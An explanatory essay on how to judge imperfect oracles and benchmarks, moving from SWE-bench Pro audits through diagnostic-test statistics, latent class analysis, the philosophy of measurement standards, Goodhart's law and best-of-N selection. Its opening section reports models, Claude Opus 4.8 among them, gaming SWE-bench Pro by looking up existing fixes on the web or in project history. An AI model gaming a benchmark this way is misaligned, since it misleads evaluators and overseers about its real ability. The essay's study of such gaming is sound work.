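The top scores on Pro are a reason to suspect that models look up solutions they don't remember. Both of OpenAI's reviews found that roughly a quarter of Pro's tasks had faults that could make a correct patch fail, not counting tasks whose tests check too little. A model that failed these tasks and solved all the others would score about 75%, but the best score was 80.3%. Some of the faulty tasks may have been passable without help, or the models may have had help, such as solutions they looked up.

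In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain looked for such help in the records of 731 runs on SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. An AI auditor read each record without knowing whether the run had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had found the existing fix instead of working one out. The model usually found the fix on the public web, but sometimes found it in its copy of the project, which still contained the project's later history.

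Jain's team then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the score of an older model, Opus 4.6, changed by less than one point. Jain works for Cursor, which has an interest in this result because it sells a competing model and has its own benchmark. But the score of Cursor's own model fell even more, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

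With open access, Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks, and it used an existing repair on 63% of them, or about 400. With access closed, it passed only about 100 fewer tasks, so it apparently didn't need the existing repair for about three-quarters of those 400. A retrieved answer therefore doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task itself.

Looking up a repair isn't always wrong. A programmer who finds that someone has already repaired the same bug should use that repair, and Jain accepts that open access may be part of what an evaluator wants to test. The problem arises when the evaluator reports the score as the ability to repair new bugs, which have no existing repair to look up.

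The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the project history. The Decoder reports that after the firm substituted another benchmark, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. The new benchmark has different tasks, so copying may explain only part of the change.

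## Judging an oracle when no perfect standard exists

OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro found different numbers of broken tasks, and nobody had a better list to check them against. Medical researchers are often in the same position. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* gives the example of researchers who compare new malaria tests with the judgement of an expert at a microscope, usually without knowing how accurate the expert is. Statisticians have worked out how such a comparison distorts the results, and their arithmetic applies to any audit of an oracle.

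### How a fallible reference distorts an audit

In medicine, a test's sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. For an oracle used to detect faulty programs, sensitivity is the share of faulty programs it rejects (1 − false accept rate), and specificity is the share of sound programs it accepts (1 − false reject rate).

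Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty, and an auditor's reference standard is 95% sensitive and 95% specific. It rejects 95 of the faulty programs but also 45 of the 900 sound ones, so it lists 140 programs as faulty. A perfect judge would reject exactly the 100 faulty programs, 95 of which are on that list. If the auditor takes the list as the truth, the perfect judge seems to have caught 95 of 140 faulty programs, a sensitivity of 68%.

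Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives the general formula. Let *p* be the base rate, *s* and *t* the judge's true sensitivity and specificity, and *S* and *T* those of the reference. If the judge and the reference make their mistakes independently, then

apparent sensitivity = [*p*·*S*·*s* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *T*)(1 − *t*)] / [*p*·*S* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *T*)]

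The denominator is the share of programs that the reference rejects. The numerator is the share that the judge and the reference both reject, which includes faulty programs they both catch and sound ones they both reject by mistake. A perfect judge never rejects a sound program, so the numerator includes only faulty programs and the ratio is 0.095/0.14, or 68%.

The perfect judge's apparent sensitivity depends heavily on the base rate of faults. With the same reference, it would be 95% if half of the programs were faulty, but 16% if only 1% were faulty, because most of the programs the reference rejected would be sound. An auditor looking for rare faults therefore needs a reference that seldom rejects sound programs. Raising the reference's specificity from 95% to 99% in the original example would raise the perfect judge's apparent sensitivity from 68% to 91%.

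Sherwin became interested in the problem because of a brain scan for a form of dementia, which researchers had evaluated against clinical criteria that were themselves only 83% sensitive and 95% specific. An auditor who knows the reference's error rates can invert the formula to estimate the judge's true sensitivity. In Sherwin's invented example, a test appears to be 76% sensitive and 80% specific when compared with a reference that is 90% sensitive and 85% specific. The corrected figures are 91% and 86%.

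But the answer depends on rates that the auditor may not know well. Sherwin repeats the calculation with a reference that is 75% sensitive and 90% specific, and reports a corrected specificity of 100%, although his formula gives 101.5%. An impossible result like this can arise by chance in a small study, but it may also mean that the assumed error rates are wrong or that the errors aren't independent.

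### Errors that two judges share

If a judge and the reference tend to make the same mistakes, the audit can make the judge look more accurate than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which 20% of patients have typhoid and the reference test detects half of them, with no false alarms. Among 1,000 patients, the reference detects 100 of the 200 who are ill. A new test detects 160 of the 200, a true sensitivity of 80%.

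If the new test's misses are unrelated to the reference's, it will find 80 of the reference's 100 patients, and the audit will correctly put its sensitivity at 80%. Suppose instead that both tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4. The new test still finds 160 ill patients, but 96 of them are among the reference's 100, so its apparent sensitivity is 96%. The audit can't count the patients that both tests missed, because nobody knows they are ill.

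A judge that copied the reference would look perfect. In the example with 1,000 programs, its apparent sensitivity would be 100% even though it was wrong about 50 programs. The audit would therefore place it above the perfect judge, which has an apparent sensitivity of 68%.

High agreement between an oracle and a reference is hard to interpret unless the auditor knows something about where the errors in each come from. A language model that grades essays may agree with human graders because both give higher marks to better arguments, or just to longer essays.

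### Estimating error rates without a reference

In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that it's sometimes possible to estimate the error rates of two tests without treating either as the truth. Their method is a form of latent class analysis, where the "latent" class is the true status of each case, which nobody observes.

The analyst applies both tests to two groups with different base rates. The six unknowns are the sensitivity (*s*) and specificity (*t*) of each test and the base rate (*p*) in each group. There are also six independent facts, because each group produces four counts (both tests positive, only the first, only the second, and neither) and any three of them determine the fourth. According to *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, the share of a group that tests positive on both is *p*·*s*₁·*s*₂ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*₁)(1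 − *t*₂), where the subscripts refer to the two tests.

For example, suppose two judges examine 1,000 programs from each of two teams.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges reject | 410 | 90 |
| Only judge 1 rejects | 90 | 90 |
| Only judge 2 rejects | 90 | 90 |
| Both judges accept | 410 | 730 |

Solving the equations gives each judge a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and makes 50% of Team A's programs and 10% of Team B's faulty. These figures reproduce the table. Of Team A's 500 faulty programs, both judges would reject 81%, or 405, and they would both wrongly reject 1% of the 500 sound ones, or 5, which adds up to 410. (A mirror-image solution, in which each judge is wrong 90% of the time, fits equally well. The analyst has to assume that the judges do better than chance.)

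One group is enough if there are three tests. Researchers often use the method for animal diseases that have no perfect test. For example, *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* applies four tests for a tapeworm to a single group of foxes.

The method relies on three assumptions. The groups must have different base rates, since otherwise the second group adds no new information. Each test must have the same error rates in both groups, which is doubtful if one team's mistakes are harder to spot than the other's. Finally, among cases with the same true status, an error by one test must not make an error by the other more or less likely. This last assumption, conditional independence, is the most dangerous because it may be impossible to tell from the counts that it's false.

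The counts in the table also fit a very different account. Suppose half of Team A's programs are faulty, all of Team B's are sound, and each judge is right only 82% of the time. Both judges are wrong on 9% of programs, and each is wrong alone on another 9%. These rates are the same for faulty and sound programs. An analyst who assumed the judges' errors were independent would conclude that 81 of the 90 Team B programs that both judges rejected were faulty, when none were. A larger sample wouldn't show which account is right, because both imply the same proportions.

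Analysts can add terms for shared errors to their model, but they then need more information than two tests in two groups provide. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* describes four tests for a disease of sheep and goats. Two of them measured the same biological process, which made independence implausible from the start, so the researchers included a term for errors the two shared. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* warns that the estimates from any latent class analysis depend to some extent on the analyst's choice of model.

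The hidden class represents whatever property best explains why the tests agree, which may not be correctness. If two essay judges both respond to length, the analysis may accurately separate long essays from short ones, and the analyst may then label the two classes "good" and "bad".

### The regress of standards

Sherwin's correction needs the reference's error rates, and Hui and Walter's method needs independent errors. An auditor could investigate either, but only by making more measurements, which would raise the same questions. This suggests a general argument that nobody can justify trusting any verdict:

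1. Nobody should trust a verdict without a reason to trust the standard that produced it.
2. The only reason to trust a standard is that its verdicts have turned out to be right.
3. Finding out whether those verdicts are right takes further verdicts, and premise 1 applies to these as well.

An auditor who accepts all three premises can keep looking for new standards forever, return to one already used, or stop at one they have no reason to trust. None of these options seems to justify the original verdict.

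The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus used a version of this argument against philosophers who claimed to have a criterion of truth. In the twentieth century, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm stated this "problem of the criterion" as two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know it? We seem unable to answer either without first answering the other.

Chisholm distinguished three responses. Methodists start with a rule for deciding what counts as knowledge and accept its results. Particularists start with cases that seem certain and accept a rule only if it gets those cases right. Sceptics say neither starting point is justified, so they suspend judgement.

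The leap-year function shows the weakness of methodism. A tester who starts with the rule "every fourth year is a leap year" and never lets a case count against it can't discover that the rule is wrong. A particularist can discover the error by knowing that 1900 was not a leap year. Auditors take the particularist's approach when they test an oracle on cases with known answers. That approach doesn't help when nobody is certain of any case, as with the engineer's program for predicting how a new bridge will sway, and it doesn't settle disputes between people who are certain of opposite things. Chisholm favoured particularism himself but admitted that it begs the question. Scepticism avoids that charge, but it doesn't help whoever has to decide whether to open the bridge.

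In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that scientists trying to detect something new face a similar circle, which he called the experimenters' regress. His main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. They couldn't tell whether their detectors worked without knowing whether there were waves to find, and they couldn't know that without a working detector. Collins concluded that experiments alone couldn't end the dispute, and that it ended partly through social processes, such as judgements about which scientists to believe.

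The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied in the 1990s that the physicists who rejected Weber's claim had good reasons. They had put artificial pulses of known energy into their detectors and found that Weber's method of analysis detected the pulses less well than their own. Collins answered that this is good evidence only if real waves affect a detector in the same way as the pulses. The objection is reasonable, and it also applies to Chen's planted faults.

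Franklin's other evidence is harder to dismiss. Weber had reported that his detector and another laboratory's picked up signals at the same moments, but he had misread the time zones, and the recordings were about four hours apart. Whatever gravitational waves are like, we can tell without a working detector that a method can't be trusted if it finds simultaneous signals in recordings made hours apart.

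The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a simpler example from Franklin and his colleagues. A mercury thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated, so using one to test whether objects expand when heated seems circular. A physicist can avoid this problem by first checking it against a thermometer that measures the pressure of a gas kept at constant volume. The gas thermometer may have faults too, but it doesn't depend on the law that the physicist is testing.

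### Thermometers without a true temperature

Physicists today can check a thermometer against another that they know is good. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang wanted to know how anyone could have tested the early ones. As he explains in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, the obvious way to find out whether mercury expands evenly is to plot its volume against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer that someone already trusts.

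This was a practical problem because thermometers disagreed. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book, compares thermometers that all read 0° in freezing water and 100° in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer read 50°, the alcohol thermometer read 44° and the water thermometer read 26°.

In the 1770s, Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which liquid was best for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating how warm the mixture should be. On his scale, where water boiled at 80°, a mixture that should have been at 40° read 38.6° on a mercury thermometer, 33.7° on an alcohol one and 19.2° on a water one. De Luc concluded that mercury was the best. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton, among others, rejected that assumption, and nobody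 could test it without a trusted thermometer.

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He assumed that an object has only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type should agree when they measure the same thing. If they don't, at least one is wrong. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350°, mercury thermometers made of two different kinds of glass read 354° and 360.5°. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3° of each other up to about 340°, so Regnault chose air for measuring high temperatures.

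Regnault could reject a type of thermometer if thermometers of that type disagreed with each other, even without knowing the true temperature of anything. Passing this test was weaker evidence than failing it, because thermometers of the same type can agree and share an error. Chang acknowledges that two types might each have passed and still disagreed, in which case the test would not have settled which to use.

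Regnault's air thermometer even contained a mercury thermometer, which measured the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang argues that this was reasonable because the tubes held so little air that an error there would hardly affect the result, and because mercury was fairly reliable at the temperatures involved. Regnault could use an instrument he had found unreliable because he knew roughly where it went wrong and how much that mattered.

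Chang calls this gradual improvement epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to learn more, and then use what they have learned to correct it. The first standard of temperature was the sense of touch. People accepted early devices in which a liquid rose and fell because the liquid usually rose when things felt warmer. Later they trusted the devices over their own hands. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then moves both to the same bucket of lukewarm water, the water feels cold to one hand and warm to the other, while the device gives a single reading.

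Chang's *Inventing Temperature* gives a smaller example, from a problem Daniel Fahrenheit had when he mixed liquids. The vessel's own temperature changed the result, so the vessel needed to start at the temperature of the mixture, which he was trying to measure. Chang's solution is to start the vessel at a guessed temperature, measure the mixture, bring the vessel to the measured temperature and repeat. Suppose the right answer is 40°, the vessel starts at 50°, and it absorbs a quarter as much heat per degree as the liquid. The first reading is 42°, the second 40.4° and the third 40.08°. The readings get closer to the right answer even though nobody knows it in advance.

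Repetition corrects only the error from the vessel. If the thermometer always reads 3° too high, the readings will settle at 43°, and their stability might make the experimenter more confident in the wrong answer. Chang accepts that iteration can also fail. One of his examples is alchemy, which produced useful discoveries but no way of making gold.

### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the thermometer as an example in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, half a century before Chang's book. They asked how psychologists could test a measure of something like anxiety, which has no unquestionable standard. Checking each standard against a more authoritative one would lead to what they called "infinite frustration".

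Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychologist who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a certain drawing are compulsively rigid. The psychologist could compare the results with a psychiatrist's ratings, but the psychiatrist may have rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter, which isn't clearly better evidence than counting dots. They say it would be arbitrary to treat the psychiatrist's ratings as the standard and the drawing as the test. If the two agree, they probably both reflect a common factor.

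To find out what that factor is, psychologists need a theory that predicts how it relates to other things they can observe. Cronbach and Meehl call this web of predictions a nomological network. Suppose scores on an anxiety test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test could instead be measuring academic ambition, since ambitious students would also dread failing. But suppose the scores also correlate at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks impair people's thinking, at 0.68 with another anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career goals. Anxiety explains this pattern better than ambition does. None of the other measures has to be perfect, because a rival explanation would have to account for all the results together.

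Cronbach and Meehl thought psychologists should estimate how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid or invalid. They give the example of a creativity test whose scores correlate 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 36% of the variation does reflect it. The true share is probably between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range but more informative than simply calling the test valid.

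A network of predictions can also protect a bad test. When two measures of the same trait disagree, either measure or the theory could be wrong, so a test's supporters can keep blaming something other than the test. Cronbach and Meehl say that nobody can maintain a claim about a test if its predictions repeatedly fail. But they also say that if a child has an IQ of 135 and three teachers complain that the child is stupid, psychologists should normally trust the test and ask what has distorted the teachers' judgement. The case for trusting the test here is weaker than the case for trusting a thermometer over a hand. People had reason to trust thermometers because using them made other physical measurements more regular, and physicists later had a theory that explained why they worked. Psychologists need comparable evidence for an IQ test before they trust it over the teachers whose judgements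 first gave people a reason to take it seriously.

### How benchmark makers support their claims

Makers of AI benchmarks often claim to measure things as hard to define as anxiety. For the paper *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how their makers supported such claims.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
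|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, often because the term has several meanings, as "harmlessness" does. So only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition the reviewers thought was widely agreed. Without one, it's hard to say which results would count against a benchmark, and evaluators can't begin to apply Cronbach and Meehl's method.

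The 53.4% figure counts any evidence for construct validity, however weak, so it isn't the share of benchmarks that are valid. A benchmark that lacks an argument for its validity also isn't necessarily invalid, since its tasks may be well chosen.

The review also relied on fallible judges. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other reviewers could therefore have produced somewhat different percentages. But disagreements of this size are unlikely to hide widespread use of statistical tests, which only 16% of the benchmarks appeared to have.

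*Measuring what Matters* uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to show which claims a benchmark can support. The review treats GSM8K as a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, although models score much lower on new questions of the same kind, probably because they saw some of the originals in training. GSM8K's makers also describe it as useful for studying "informal reasoning", but that claim needs more evidence, because a model might fail a problem by misreading the question or making an arithmetical slip. The review suggests measuring reading and reasoning separately, and letting the scoring program do the arithmetic. Each change would rule out one of these explanations for a low score, much as the low correlation with career goals counted against ambition in the anxiety example.

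### Better standards that are still fallible

Although every standard can be wrong, some are better than others, and an audit can do more than replace one opinion with another. Suppose we copy the table of leap years that has the wrong entry for 1900 and correct only that entry. Any other mistakes are in both tables, so the corrected copy is a better guide to the calendar rule, and we can know this without knowing whether it's perfect.

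Even a mediocre referee can often tell which of two judges is more accurate. Suppose two judges give verdicts on 1,000 programs and disagree on 60 of them. They are both right or both wrong on the other 940, so any difference in accuracy comes from the 60. Judge A is right on 55 of these and judge B on the other 5. A referee who is right 80% of the time, whichever judge is correct, will side with A about 45 times and with B about 15. The referee understates A's lead but still picks the better judge, and would tend to do so with any accuracy above 50%.

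The regress argument wrongly treats trust as all or nothing. Premise 2 also leaves out other reasons to trust or distrust a standard, such as how it works and whether its results contradict each other. Regnault had good reason to reject mercury thermometers at high temperatures before anyone knew whether air thermometers were accurate, and physicists had good reason to doubt Weber's analysis before anyone had built a detector that could find gravitational waves.

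But the referee's errors must not favour one of the judges. If the referee tends to make the same mistakes as B, and agrees with B on 40 of the 55 programs that B got wrong, B will appear to be the better judge. For this reason, Xie and colleagues' brute-force programs were better referees than another panel of language models would have been.

A referee can't help when the question isn't yet specific enough to have an answer, as with the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues couldn't classify.

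## What happens when the best-scoring answers are selected

An audit estimates how often an oracle is wrong about the outputs in a sample, but people then use the oracle to choose among other outputs. A programmer may ask a language model for a hundred versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests, or a chemist may score a million candidate molecules and synthesize the ten with the highest scores. The outputs they keep are not a random sample, because they were chosen for their scores. An output may have scored well because it is good, or because the oracle is wrong about it.

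### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart described a related problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy. He warned that a regularity in economic data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was writing about British universities, and thought that the more people expected an upper second-class degree, the less the grade distinguished one student from another. Her version is too strong as a general rule, because choosing by an imperfect measure often still improves the result.

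*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law. In the regressional form, choosing high-scoring outputs also means choosing ones whose scores are too high by mistake. In the extremal form, the highest scores lie in a range where the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds. The causal and adversarial forms arise when people or systems act on the measure or on what it measures. The regressional and extremal forms need only selection, so they can occur even if nobody tries to cheat.

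*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional form with the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player. For the extremal form, Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for, so a formula that predicts damage from measured wind speed may work on ordinary days and fail in a hurricane.

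### Trying until an answer passes

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*. The oracle accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones. Out of all attempts, a share *p* are correct and pass, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table shows what happens to 10,000 attempts if an audit has correctly put the false accept rate *f* at 1%.

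| Chance that an attempt is correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 80 | 96% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

The oracle is equally good in every row, but harder questions produce more wrong answers for each right one.

More attempts do not help with this. Ten times as many attempts produce ten times as many correct answers and ten times as many false accepts, so the ratio stays the same. What more attempts do improve is the chance that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for submitting one accepted answer after *N* attempts. Let *s* be the chance that a single attempt passes, which is *p* + (1 − *p*)*f* if the oracle never rejects a correct answer. The chance of submitting a correct answer is then

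(*p*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes. It approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the expression approaches *p*/*s*, the share in the first table. The figures below are for *p* = 1% and *f* = 1%.

| Attempts | At least one is correct | At least one passes | The submitted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.2% | 9.2% |
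| 100 | 63.4% | 86.6% | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50.3% |

After ten attempts, the oracle's errors reduce the programmer's chance of submitting a correct answer by less than half a percentage point. After a thousand, at least one attempt is almost certainly correct, but the programmer submits a wrong one half the time.

The limit rises only if the model or the oracle improves. If a model is right once in a thousand attempts and the programmer wants 95% of accepted answers to be correct, the false accept rate has to fall to about 0.0053%. By the rule of three, an auditor would have to re-judge about 57,000 wrong answers and find no false accepts to confirm that rate.

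False rejects also matter here, even though the model can try again, unless the oracle never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose 1% of the model's answers are correct (*p* = 1%) and the oracle accepts 1% of the wrong ones. If the oracle rejects half of the correct answers instead of none, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 50% to 34%.

The result also depends on how the false accepts are spread over the questions. Suppose one question in a hundred has tests that accept anything, and the tests for the other 99 are perfect. An auditor who pooled the wrong answers to all the questions would again report a false accept rate of 1%. But with enough attempts, a model that is right 1% of the time would end up answering about 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% if every question's tests accepted 1% of wrong answers. A programmer who plans to make many attempts therefore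 needs to know how the false accepts are spread as well as their average rate.

### Weak models and imperfect tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, were among the first to show why a weak language model may not match a strong one by trying again until its program passes the tests, as some researchers had hoped. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of simple programming tasks. The tests that come with each task served as the oracle, and more extensive tests that other researchers had written later served as the reference standard.

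They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP, then counted how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. One such program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Many of the weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts of their own, because the share of their accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on its first attempt. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, more than a tenth of the programs accepted by the original tests were wrong.

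Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave a model one point for submitting a correct program, deducted points for a wrong one, and gave nothing if no program passed. When the penalty for a wrong program was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this experiment, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts.

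There is a best number of attempts because tasks differ in difficulty and a rejected program is evidence that the task is hard, even though each attempt at a given task has the same chance of success. Stroebl and colleagues use a simple model of this, with figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. The table follows from these figures.

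| Attempt on which a program first passes | Chance before the attempt that the task is hard | Chance that the accepted program is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 16% |
| Second | 83% | 42% |
| Third | 97% | 58% |

A program that passes on the third attempt is more likely to be wrong than right. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the programmer should stop trying after two failures.

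These numbers don't give a general rule for when to stop. For some models, the best number of attempts was much higher when wrong programs did little harm, and if they do none, further attempts can't make the outcome worse. Stroebl and colleagues did not measure how much harm wrong programs do in practice.

### What later work changed

Iyengar reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released and found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of GPT-4o's. This is compatible with the earlier finding because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong.

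A stronger model's wrong programs can pass more often even while more of its accepted programs are correct, because it writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose a model with Vicuna's false accept rate is right 10% of the time, and one with GPT-4o's rate is right 85% of the time. About 88% of the first model's accepted programs are correct, compared with about 95% of the second's, even though the second model's wrong programs pass about twenty times as often.

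Iyengar also tested whether more judging solves the problem. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language model judges. Replacing a single call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance rose proportionally more for wrong answers, so the vote didn't help. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, a vote helps only against errors that most of the judges don't share.

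Whether to use an oracle can depend on the number of attempts. In Iyengar's data for SWE-bench Verified, an agent that wrote one patch and submitted it succeeded 32.5% of the time. Discarding the patch whenever a model judge put its chance of being correct below 50% reduced this to 25.1%, because some discarded patches were correct and the agent had no others to submit. A strict threshold was worth using only when the agent wrote about four or more patches. Iyengar recommends using a small labelled pilot to choose the number of attempts and the threshold, which came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available choice in each setting. The pilot needs correct labels, so it depends on a reference standard just as an audit does.

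### Designs that satisfied one predictor

A search program can put much more optimisation pressure on an oracle than repeated sampling can, because it can keep adjusting an output until the oracle accepts it. In *Auditing Discovery Claims*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in RNA design. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, and it folds when units in different parts of the chain pair with each other. The designer looks for a sequence of units that will produce a desired fold.

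The study used 60 target folds, all pseudoknots, in which some of the pairs cross. For example, the first unit might pair with the tenth while the fifth pairs with the fifteenth. Chen and colleagues relied on programs that predict how a sequence will fold and did not make any of the molecules. They counted a design as successful only if the predicted pairs matched the target exactly.

Their design procedure proposed a sequence and repaired it until a predictor called pKiss gave the desired fold. It succeeded on 43 of the 60 targets. They then tested the 43 designs with ProbKnot, a predictor the procedure had never used, and it predicted the desired fold for 2 of them. Only 1 of the 60 targets had a design that satisfied pKiss, ProbKnot and a third predictor, ShapeKnots.

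ProbKnot might simply be strict, so Chen and colleagues ran the same check on designs by DesiRNA, an existing program that optimises the energy of the fold instead. According to pKiss, DesiRNA had solved exactly the same 43 targets. ProbKnot confirmed 26 of DesiRNA's designs, so neither its strictness nor the difficulty of the targets can explain why it confirmed only 2 of the first procedure's designs. The two methods differ in more than the score they optimise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation pressure. But the result is what we would expect if the first procedure had found sequences whose folds pKiss predicts incorrectly.

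The 59 of 60 targets without a unanimous design may still have working designs. On 80 natural pseudoknots with known structures, pKiss recovered the crossing pairs in 20%, ShapeKnots in 11% and ProbKnot in 4%, so requiring all three to agree will reject most good designs. Even the one unanimous design may be wrong, because the predictors share assumptions about the energy of folding. Finding out how many designs work would require laboratory tests, and the answer could be far from both 43 and 1.

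Chen and colleagues then built a second procedure whose designs had to satisfy pKiss and ProbKnot during the search. Depending on the run, it produced designs that all three predictors accepted for 3 to 8 of the targets. That is an improvement, but two of the three predictors were now part of what the procedure optimised.

### The highest of many scores

Many oracles give a score instead of a verdict, as when a model judge marks essays out of 100. Best-of-*N* sampling takes the highest-scoring of *N* outputs. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it the most popular way to use an oracle to improve a language model's answers without further training.

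Suppose each output has a true value *G*, and its score is *M* = *G* + *X*, where *X* is an error unrelated to *G*. Let both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0. If they also have the same variance, *G* and *X* are interchangeable, so on average each makes up half of any given score. An output that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. If the variances are σ_G² and σ_X², the expected true value of an output with score *m* is

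E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_X²)

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in value. If the scores have no error, it is 1, and each score equals the true value. If nearly all the variation is error, the fraction is close to 0, and a high score is very weak evidence of high value.

For example, suppose someone picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs, and the true values and scoring errors each have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58 above the mean. On average, half of that is error, so the winner's expected true value is only 2.29 above the mean.

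The winner's score overstates its true value by a factor of two, and the winner is usually not the best output, since the output with the highest true value among 1,000 averages 3.24. Selection is still better than picking an output at random, which would give an expected value of 0, and the chance that the winner is worse than average is only about one in a thousand. The winner's expected true value also rises with the number of outputs, from 1.09 among 10 to 1.77 among 100 and 2.72 among 10,000.

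*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional form the easiest to beat, because Bayes' theorem tells us how far to discount a high score. Manheim and Garrabrant say it can't be avoided. Both are right. Halving the winning score gives a sound estimate of that output's true value, but we can't tell from the scores which output has the true value of 3.24.

Discounting can also change which output to choose when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one hurried marker gives an essay 4.6, with an error variance of 1, and four equally hurried markers give another essay an average of 4.0. The four markers' errors are unrelated, so their average has an error variance of 0.25. The expected true values are 2.3 for the first essay and 3.2 for the second, so the essay with the lower score is the better choice.

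### When large errors are common

When errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones almost never happen. Suppose instead that a fault in the scoring program adds 10 points to one output in 1,000, whatever its quality. Everything else is as before.

| Outputs compared | Winner's expected true value without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
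| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
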